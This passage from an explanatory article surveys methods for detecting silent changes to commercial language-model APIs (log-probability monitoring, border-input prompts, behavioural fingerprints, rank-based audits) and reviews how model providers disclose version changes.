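2. Repeat this to collect two sets of readings, such as those from the last 24 hours and the 24 hours before.
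3. For each token, calculate its average log-probability in each set and the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences over all the tokens.

Identical requests give slightly different readings because they share a processor with other customers' requests and may go to different machines. A shuffling test shows how large a difference this noise alone could produce.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small models in 290 ways, for example by adding noise to their parameters or training them a little further. The method could detect a single additional training step. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it may not be more accurate. At the prices of one OpenAI model, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with the method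 and $332 with the algebra test.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one company, for over four months. The combined observation time was about 43 years, or some 375,000 hourly comparisons. Testing each comparison at the 5% level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms, so they instead counted a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

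This strict rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected models whose parameters are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The rule found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed. Of the four companies the researchers asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly.

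The method also needs a service that reports log-probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, reported them. The method can miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. A dishonest provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and send it to the old model.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

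A customer who sees only a model's output can use carefully chosen prompts to detect small changes in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use what they call border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most probable first output.

A language model gives each possible next token i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

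p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which customers can often set. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. If two tokens tie for the highest score, each comes up half the time.

Suppose a small change to the model raises the score of one of the tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take about a million answers to detect, according to Lorden's formula. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough. But if one token had started with a lead of 1, it would have come up practically every time at this lower temperature, before and after the change.

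For two tokens, the strength of the evidence from each answer depends on the ratio

p(1 − p) × (change in the gap between the scores)² / T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens. If they are tied, p(1 − p) is ¼, and the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the same contrast holds for any number of tokens and for almost every direction in which a model's parameters can change slightly.

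Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but near-ties behave like ties because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly between requests. To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

The simplest test collects answers to a border input before and after a possible change, and raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two samples. If k tokens are equally probable and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

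k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the samples. With two tied tokens, 50 old answers and three new ones, this is 25%, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. With ten new answers it is 0.2%. The practical version uses five border inputs with three new answers each. The chance that every one of the five gives the same token three times in a row is about one in 1,000.

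This version had an AUROC of 0.9 on altered copies of small models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only the output cost $67 and had an AUROC of 0.88. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

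### Behavioural fingerprints

Border inputs are specific to each model, and a customer may have to find new ones after a change. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the same fixed prompts for every endpoint. They send 800 short requests and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint.

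For each prompt, they compare the old answers X with the new answers Y using the energy distance:

2 × average distance(X, Y) − average distance(X, X′) − average distance(Y, Y′)

Here X′ and Y′ are further answers from the same samples as X and Y. If the old and new answers come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. A shuffling test turns the total over all prompts into a p-value. The monitor then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints in a way that stays valid under repeated checking, like the gambler's winnings described earlier. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

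In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and less precise arithmetic at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Another host serving the same model triggered an alarm at nearly every check. An endpoint that varies constantly has no stable baseline, so it is hard to tell when it has changed.

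All these methods are also less effective when only some requests reach the altered model. A customer who sent one request an hour during the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by mixing answers from a model with answers from an altered copy. Its test ranks each answer from a service against 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models that the customer can also run. The test detected a heavily compressed copy of Google's Gemma model 39% of the time, averaged over all shares of altered answers from 0 to 100%. It detected a more lightly compressed copy only 5% of the time, no better than raising alarms at random.

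### When a detected change is harmless

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the output has changed, but its quality may not have. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. Zhu and colleagues found that an older test always flagged one company's copy of a Mistral model. The company's software was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and once they restored it, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

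Even a change that makes most answers better can harm a particular customer. The customer's software may expect dates in a certain format, or the customer may have tested the old model for safety. An alarm that the model has changed gives the customer a reason to repeat those tests. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their cheap monitors this way, to decide when to run a more expensive evaluation.

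The monitors can also miss a drop in quality. All three changes to Claude Code were in the program that customers use or in its instructions, and Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected. A monitor that sent "x" to the API would therefore have had no change to detect. To cover such products, an outsider would have to run realistic programming tasks, including long sessions with breaks, through the program itself, which would cost much more.

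### What providers disclose

Customers would need fewer tests if providers announced their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the public documents of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed.

All nine developers offered model names with a date or version number, but only two published a complete list of the current version behind each general name. The general name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten successive releases in 19 months. Seven developers published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its results came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

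The developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 for disclosure, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. One person assigned the scores, and a second checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies publish, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models more often.

Some hosts already disclose more. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate gives every deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new one. These identifiers help only if the host reports them honestly, but they show that precise version records are practical.

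Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers repeat their safety tests after a large change in capability, update their documents when behaviour drifts past a threshold, and log every change to components such as instructions, filters and routing. They do not settle what the thresholds should be. Six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it, so a customer who monitors an endpoint might be breaking the developer's rules. For this reason, Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for independent testing.

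No disclosure rule can make a company announce a bug that it hasn't noticed. But a public log of changes could still have helped in the spring of 2026. It would have listed the 26 March change to how Claude Code handled old reasoning, giving users who saw Claude become forgetful after that date a specific change to suspect.
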